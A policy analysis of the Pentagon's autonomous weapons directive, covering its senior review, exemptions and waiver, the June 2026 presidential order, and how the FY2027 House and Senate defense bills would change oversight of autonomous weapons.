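Most of this debate goes back to the Pentagon's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, more than six years after the directive was issued. Spokesperson Elissa Smith made the statement when Breaking Defense raised the possibility that the waiver allowed secret programs to include lethal AI. There are several possible explanations for why no review had been required, and more than one may be true.

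The exemptions covered new weapons as well as those that predated the directive. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at a tank, were just entering Army service in 2019. They can fire without a person choosing each target, but they were exempt from senior review because they defend a crewed vehicle.

It is also likely that nobody had formally proposed a weapon outside the exemptions. In a 2022 edition of its primer, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the Congressional Research Service said that no weapon was known to have gone through the review because the United States wasn't known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Breaking Defense reporter thought the main barrier was cultural. Every officer and official he had talked to about the subject over at least eight years had wanted AI to help people rather than replace them.

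Gregory Allen, who wrote the 2022 CSIS article, preferred a third explanation, that the difficulty of the review had deterred proposals. Evidence in his article suggests that confusion about the policy also played a part, since an officer who thinks the Pentagon bans a weapon won't ask for it, even if the review is easy. In April 2021, General Mike Murray, who ran Army Futures Command, said he believed current policy required a person in any decision to use lethal force against another human.

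Waivers are the least likely explanation because none is publicly known, although Smith's wording doesn't rule one out. Her statement would also be true if a service had wrongly classified a weapon as exempt and nobody had noticed.

Later statements are vaguer. In August 2023, an unnamed senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" and suggested that the details were classified. The expert may have meant that a weapon had entered the review, or only that the new working group had started work. If a weapon had entered the review, somebody had by then proposed one that the exemptions didn't cover, and the difficulty of the review hadn't deterred everybody.

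Officials have since said nothing that rules out waivers or misclassified weapons. The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service primer drops the earlier statement that no weapon is known to have had the review, and says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing, or has developed, lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports in 2026 that the American military had deployed offensive ones, and no official denial that it had.

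In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military used autonomous capabilities. If that meant a person had chosen every target, there would have been no autonomous weapons to review, but Patriot had an automatic mode in 2003 and Phalanx has one now. The comment adds little, and mostly shows that the Pentagon still describes its policy with a phrase that the policy's drafters deliberately left out.

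The exemptions and a lack of proposals are enough to explain the record up to 2019. For the years since 2023, there is too little public evidence to choose between the explanations.

### Is the review demanding?

Allen counted 11 requirements in the 2012 review and expected each to need considerable evidence. He also thought it was hard to get the signatures of the military's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries, and Horowitz agreed when Allen interviewed him in January 2024. According to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Allen called the review "astonishingly senior" and Horowitz called it "a huge bureaucratic lift".

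By May 2025, after leaving the Pentagon, Horowitz was describing the same review as a simple checklist that places no undue burden on the services. This is compatible with his 2024 description if the standards are ordinary but getting three busy officials to sign twice is unusual. He was also writing for different purposes, in 2024 to show how seriously the Pentagon took autonomous weapons and in 2025 to persuade the services that policy didn't stop them from building any.

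If no weapon has gone through the review, that is poor evidence that the review is rigorous, because nobody knows whether the officials would refuse most weapons or approve all of them. A demanding review also gives a service more reason to claim an exemption, so if Allen is right about how hard the review is, critics should worry more about evasion.

Horowitz's main reply to the critics, which he gave to reporters in January 2023, is that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but lays out requirements (reported by Breaking Defense). This answers people who think the directive bans some weapons and the review is a way around the ban, but not Human Rights Watch, which agrees that nothing is prohibited and objects to the lack of a prohibition.

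He also argues that nobody has a stronger interest than the Pentagon in making American weapons work, since an unpredictable weapon is useless to a commander. That is a good reason to expect careful testing, but the Army also wanted Patriot to work, and it still didn't teach its crews about the errors it had seen in tests. Outside reviewers are useful for catching problems that an organization overlooks even when it has the right goal.

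Scharre defends the 2023 text on narrower grounds. He told Breaking Defense that it put in place "the mechanics to actually execute these review processes", which the 2012 version had not explained. Human Rights Watch also acknowledges that the new rules on modified weapons could address an older complaint that the first armed drones escaped proper review because the military had originally deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

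Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant as a "green light" for program managers, who would now know what they had to do. This is compatible with Scharre's view, because a procedure that people can follow makes it easier both to check weapons and to get them approved.

Gallego (2026), who is wary of autonomous weapons, described the directive's procedures as rigorous in his letter to Hegseth and feared that a rapid update would weaken them.

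### What still needs the senior review

The exemptions do not defeat the rule, because they leave the three officials a substantial set of weapons to review. The following weapons still need both approvals unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver or they fall outside the directive, as mines and some other categories do.

| Kind of weapon | Example | Why no exemption applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
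| Autonomous weapons that select people as targets | A gun that fires at anyone who climbs a base's fence | Autonomous weapons are exempt only against materiel |
| Autonomous weapons that use lethal or kinetic force on equipment outside the defensive uses | Harpy, or a drone that searches for parked trucks | The weapon is neither defensive nor non-lethal |
| Defensive guns and missiles that nobody can stop | An automatic gun at a remote outpost with no link to an operator | The defensive exemptions require supervision |
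| Supervised guns and missiles that defend an empty site | An interceptor at an unattended fuel depot | The base must have people on it |
| Supervised guns and missiles that defend a base against a slow, isolated threat | A gun that automatically shoots down a single surveillance drone | The attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack |

The first row applies even if the weapon is defensive, supervised and non-lethal.

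The second row includes weapons that the Pentagon may soon want. Horowitz imagines a later version of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside piloted ones. A commander sends it into a war zone to find enemy bombers and fire missiles at them without first asking a pilot. The bombers are materiel, but the aircraft would be searching for them, not intercepting an attack on a base. It would need the senior review unless the Air Force could plausibly describe it as an escort for other drones.

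### Are most autonomous weapons in service exempt?

Most of the autonomous weapons the public knows about probably do not need the senior review. Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and the active protection systems on tanks all defend people against fast attacks, and Hammerhead, the Navy's new torpedo mine, is outside the directive. Officials may have reviewed secret weapons, so nobody outside the government can give a reliable count.

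The drafters knew about the missile defenses and chose to concentrate the review on less familiar weapons, so the exemptions don't necessarily defeat the rule. But the Pentagon can't cite the review to reassure people about the autonomous weapons it is known to have. That reassurance has to come from the weapons' testing, training and record, which for Patriot includes shooting down two friendly aircraft.

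### Are the most worrying weapons exempt?

The exemptions mostly do not cover the weapons that worry campaigners. No exemption covers the weapon they fear most, one that picks out people to kill. Senior officials would also have to approve long-range drones that hunt for vehicles. Horowitz shares some of the campaigners' concern. He finds it easier to imagine proving that an autonomous weapon works against ships or planes than against individual people, let alone that it can judge whether a person is a combatant.

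An armed drone that escorts other drones can be exempt even while it attacks crewed vehicles, and Hammerhead can sink a crewed submarine. The review hardly covers targeting software, which is some people's main concern, because a homing munition is exempt no matter how briefly its operator considered the target.

Human Rights Watch would still object to weapons that need review, because officials may approve them. Narrowing the exemptions wouldn't address that objection, which is an argument for a ban.

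### Can a service evade the review?

Critics are right that a service decides for itself whether a weapon is exempt, based on how it intends to use the weapon. This is their strongest claim. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

The AI scientist Stuart Russell raised this problem in 2019 about ATLAS, an Army project. ATLAS was meant to help ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage" targets at least three times faster than crews could manually. The Army insisted that a person would always make the final decision to fire, which would make the system semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review. Russell told Breaking Defense that "the declared intention and the intention are not the same thing", and asked whether rivals should judge such programs by what they could become.

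No public evidence shows that a service has deliberately misclassified a weapon. The dispute over the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is about where to draw the line between categories, not about deliberate misclassification. Misclassifying a weapon would also be of limited use, because a commander who used it in an autonomous mode would violate the directive.

But the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, since the Pentagon doesn't discuss how it classifies particular weapons. The yearly report to Congress may not help either, because it covers lethal autonomous weapons and might leave out a weapon that a service has labeled semi-autonomous.

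## The 2026 presidential order and the defense bills: changing the exemptions

The senior review and its exemptions are Pentagon policy, not law. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks canceled it in 2023 by signing a replacement. Another Deputy Secretary could do the same without asking Congress.

A small edit could change which weapons need the review. The exemption for defending occupied bases covers only intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. If the Pentagon deleted that limit, a supervised gun that automatically shoots down a lone surveillance drone would be exempt. If it instead deleted the word "materiel", a gun that selects and shoots soldiers rushing the fence could be exempt.

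Officials might be able to change the exemptions without editing the directive. The Under Secretary for Policy issues guidance on applying it, and could interpret "defending" an uncrewed vessel to include firing at boats that are only following the vessel.

The Pentagon can rewrite its own rules quickly. Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" of his counter-drone memo 38 days after the date of the original, and Vincent reported that spokespersons did not immediately explain what had prompted the changes.

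If Congress wrote the exemptions into law, the Pentagon would need another law to widen them. The Deputy Secretary could waive a review required by law only if the law allowed waivers.

### What the June order requires

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets aims for the update and leaves the Pentagon to decide how to meet them. It does not mention the exemptions, the approving officials, the waiver or the working group.

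The update must take account of how quickly AI is changing and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It must also follow the order's general policy on AI in national security, which has four parts:

- **Adoption:** agencies should remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".
- **Adaptation:** they should make use of commercial and open-source AI.
- **Assurance:** their AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company should be able to disable a system that troops depend on.
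- **Accountability:** commanders remain responsible for protecting civil liberties, and agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

Some of these aims could support wider exemptions, and others narrower ones. An official who considers the senior review an unnecessary barrier could cite the order to argue for wider exemptions, fewer approvers or easier waivers. But the order defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". On a strict reading, that definition counts against the directive's current exemption for an autonomous jammer that flies with no data link. The Pentagon could reply that reprogramming the jammer after it lands is corrective action.

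An update could also satisfy the order without changing the exemptions. For example, the rule against companies disabling military AI concerns contracts and software access, not who approves a weapon.

There is some reason to expect looser rules. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes a January memo in which Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The privacy group EPIC objected to the June order in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). These sources are better evidence of the administration's preferences than of the future text, because the order removes nothing from the directive.

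The order also has a stricter waiver than the directive. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, but lets agency heads make exceptions for up to one year. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The Deputy Secretary's waiver of the senior review has no time limit, and the Pentagon could use the update to add one.

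### The missed deadline

No update had been published by the 3 September deadline or by early December. The latest published version is therefore still the 2023 text, with the same four exemptions, approving officials, waiver and working group.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has kept making other plans for autonomous weapons. Vincent reported on 2 December that a memo on the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command called for guidance to the joint force by 4 December and a nominee to lead the command by 7 January. Her article does not mention a new version of the directive, but this is weak evidence because the memo was about a different subject.

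The update may be unfinished, or finished but unpublished. The order also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so part of the new policy on military AI could be secret. A wholly secret directive would be hard to use, though, because engineers and program managers across the Pentagon need to know which weapons require approval.

Missing the deadline has no automatic consequence. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so it is up to the president to insist on the update.

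### Gallego's questions and the human "in the loop"

A week after the order, Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions about the update and asked for answers by 26 June. He wanted to know:

- how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by software that recommends targets
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use accidents to undermine American access to allied bases
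- how it was balancing speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate the weapons
- what protected civilians in countries that host American forces
- whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory
- who was working on preventing and responding to civilian harm, including in the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

None of the six questions is directly about which weapons would be exempt, who would approve the others, or when the Deputy Secretary could grant a waiver, so the Pentagon could answer them all in detail and still reveal little about the senior review. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back, and no reply appears to be public.

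A Pentagon official told NOTUS in a written statement that the military follows its policies, "such as ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Whether this is accurate depends on which decisions count as critical.

If every choice of target is critical, the statement describes a much stricter rule than the directive's, and the three exemptions for autonomous weapons would have no purpose. Basumallik and colleagues cite the congressional analyst Kelley Sayler, who explains that under the directive, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously".

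If the critical decision is the one to deploy the weapon, the statement is compatible with the directive but much less reassuring, because a drone could then search for vehicles for hours and attack the ones it selected. This second reading is more plausible, since the Pentagon has shown no sign of giving up automatic missile defenses. But many people who hear that a human is always in the loop will assume that somebody approves each attack.

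### What the Pentagon must already tell Congress

Congress has so far regulated the directive mainly by asking for information. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The briefing must describe the change and the reasons for it. If officials have already approved a new text without publishing it, they should still have to brief the committees by that deadline.

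The briefing comes after the change, however, and the committees cannot use it to delay a wider exemption. New guidance on interpreting the existing wording might not count as a change.

The act for fiscal year 2025 requires the yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers. An autonomous jammer might not appear in the report because it isn't lethal. Basumallik and colleagues describe no requirement that the Pentagon tell Congress each time a service finds that a weapon is exempt. Congress could therefore learn of every waiver and still not know how often the services use the exemptions.

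The act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement for notice of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may attach a classified annex. An unclassified notice isn't necessarily public, but members of Congress can discuss it more freely than a classified one.

Basumallik and colleagues point out a gap in this requirement. If the Pentagon notifies Congress that a waiver will last a year and the Deputy Secretary later extends it to five, the law doesn't require a second notice, and the yearly reports may not list waivers from earlier years. They propose that the Pentagon report when a waiver outlasts its expected duration and give regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

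### The House and Senate bills

Both chambers have considered going further in their defense authorization bills for fiscal year 2027, H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. The annual defense authorization bill sets military policy and is one of the few bills that Congress nearly always passes.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own policy, including the directive, within a year of the bill becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would put much of the policy into law. This fits the broader contrast Field (2026) draws in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, which finds the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid.

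The table compares the two committee versions, as described by Basumallik and colleagues, the Arms Control Association and NOTUS. A dash means that none of these sources describes a provision on the subject.

| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior review | — | Puts the existing process into law |
| The four exemptions | — | — |
| Waiver | — | Does not directly address it |
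| Human role | The Pentagon must have procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force | People must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and be able to supervise the weapon and stop it |
| If the autonomous system fails | — | Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control |
| Testing | — | Sets criteria and has the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation ensure that weapons work under realistic conditions |
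| Records | — | Weapons must keep data on how they selected targets |
| Incident reports | Includes provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon | Creates a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and requires reports to Congress |

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would forbid autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The text mostly follows a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft.

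The incident repository could be especially useful for exempt weapons if it covered them. A shared record of near misses would have given the people who trained Patriot's crews another chance to learn of the errors that tests had found before 2003. Records of target selection would also make breaches of the semi-autonomous exemption easier to prove.

The House bill might increase the number of exempt weapons without changing the exemptions. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic" defenses against small drones and another on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. A networked gun that protects an occupied base from a swarm can be exempt, as can a supervised gun that defends an uncrewed vessel.

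### Which exempt weapons would need the review

The presidential order does not by itself subject any exempt weapon to the senior review. The House committee's version of the defense bill doesn't either, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it. That version might require the Navy to identify who supervises a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, but the three officials would still have no vote on the gun.

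The Senate version would put the "existing" review into law, which most naturally means keeping its exemptions. If so, no exempt weapon would lose its status. If the final law instead required approval for every autonomous weapon, without repeating the exemptions, it would cover Phalanx, the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, remote interceptors, armed escorts for drones, and autonomous jammers. Congress would then have to decide whether to require approval for weapons already in service or only for new and modified ones.

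Homing missiles would remain outside even that broad rule if the Pentagon continued to classify them as semi-autonomous. Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, but these are different from requiring three senior officials to approve a weapon.

A separate 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress defines autonomous weapons to include operator-supervised ones, as the directive does. The directive exempts many of these supervised weapons from the review. Without similar exemptions, a law that combined this definition with a general duty to seek approval would require approval for many weapons that the directive exempts.

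Even if the exemptions survived, exempt weapons might have to meet stricter design rules. The Senate committee wants operators to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. If this requirement applied literally to every weapon the directive covers, it would rule out a radar-homing missile that nobody can recall after launch and a jammer with no data link.

Another 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, with similar clauses, avoids this problem by requiring supervision and a way to intervene only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The rule would ban some ordinary weapons without these qualifications, but a designer could use them to argue that a drone built to fight through jamming doesn't need a way for its operator to stop it.

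The Senate version might also affect weapons that now depend on a waiver. Basumallik and colleagues think it unclear whether the waiver would still apply, because the bill sets its own standards and doesn't mention the waiver. Without it, a commander who urgently needed a drone to hunt rocket launchers would have to wait for the three officials to approve the weapon. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by stating whether the Deputy Secretary may still waive the review and for how long.

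### Where the bills stand

Neither version had become law by early December 2026, and no compromise text was public. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The House also arranged to attach an unrelated bill on voter eligibility.

The bill had more trouble in the Senate, where a 14 July motion to limit debate on whether to take it up got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion to take up the bill on 27 July. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the military spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the policy bill as S. 4784.

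The autonomy rules could still become law despite the delay. Since fiscal year 1977, Congress has enacted the defense bill an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October. In early December, the 2027 bill was only a few weeks behind that average. Negotiators could keep the House's order to update the directive, the Senate's detailed rules, parts of both, or neither.

If the House provision became law at the end of 2026, the Pentagon would have until the end of 2027 to comply, almost 16 months longer than the president gave it. The Pentagon could first publish the overdue update that the president ordered, but might have to revise it again to add the procedures on command responsibility.

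### Should the rule be law or policy?

The main argument for leaving the exemptions to the Pentagon is that weapons change quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be outdated after six months. Just Security also calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions, and updates would take longer if each one needed a vote in both chambers of Congress.

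A law could also make mistakes in the exemptions harder to fix. If Congress had enacted the 2012 exemptions, the Pentagon would have needed another law to exempt a supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel. If Congress enacted the 2023 exemptions word for word, it would keep their flaws, such as the lack of a limit to local defense in the exemption for uncrewed craft.

However, the Pentagon hasn't used its flexibility much. More than ten years passed between the two versions of the directive, and the Pentagon failed to publish an update by the president's deadline. Congress normally passes a defense authorization act every year, so it could amend a law more often than the Pentagon has rewritten the policy, though the difficulty of passing the 2027 bill shows that this yearly schedule isn't fully reliable.

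The case for a law is that the review should not depend on whoever runs the Pentagon. An administration can now drop the review if it finds it inconvenient, and would only have to brief Congress afterward. Horowitz told NOTUS that he isn't especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thinks Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force.

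Putting that principle into law would not do much on its own, because exempt weapons must already allow for appropriate human judgment. NOTUS reports that the Senate bill doesn't explain in detail what that judgment must involve. A service could satisfy such a law with the same weapons and exemptions it has now.

A more useful law would require the senior review and name the officials who conduct it, but let the Pentagon revise the exemptions after giving Congress notice. A 60-day wait before a wider exemption took effect, for example, would give lawmakers time to object or block it. The Pentagon could still narrow an exemption immediately. This would let the Pentagon update the rules as technology changes while making it harder to weaken them quietly.

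Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could put all or part of the directive into law while preserving the Pentagon's ability to depart from it when necessary. If Congress chose detailed rules, they would consider having the rules expire after one or two years to force lawmakers to revisit them. But the rules could expire during an unrelated political dispute, and the directive would then still apply only if the Pentagon had kept it.

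A law would not guarantee compliance either. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, although the Pentagon was not required to announce it.

Two sections of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) limit travel money for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one of the officials who conduct the senior review. According to Field, the bill uses travel restrictions to push officials to meet set objectives. This pressure may work when a report is late, since anyone can see that it hasn't arrived. It would be much less effective against a service that wrongly classified a drone as semi-autonomous, because Congress might never find out.
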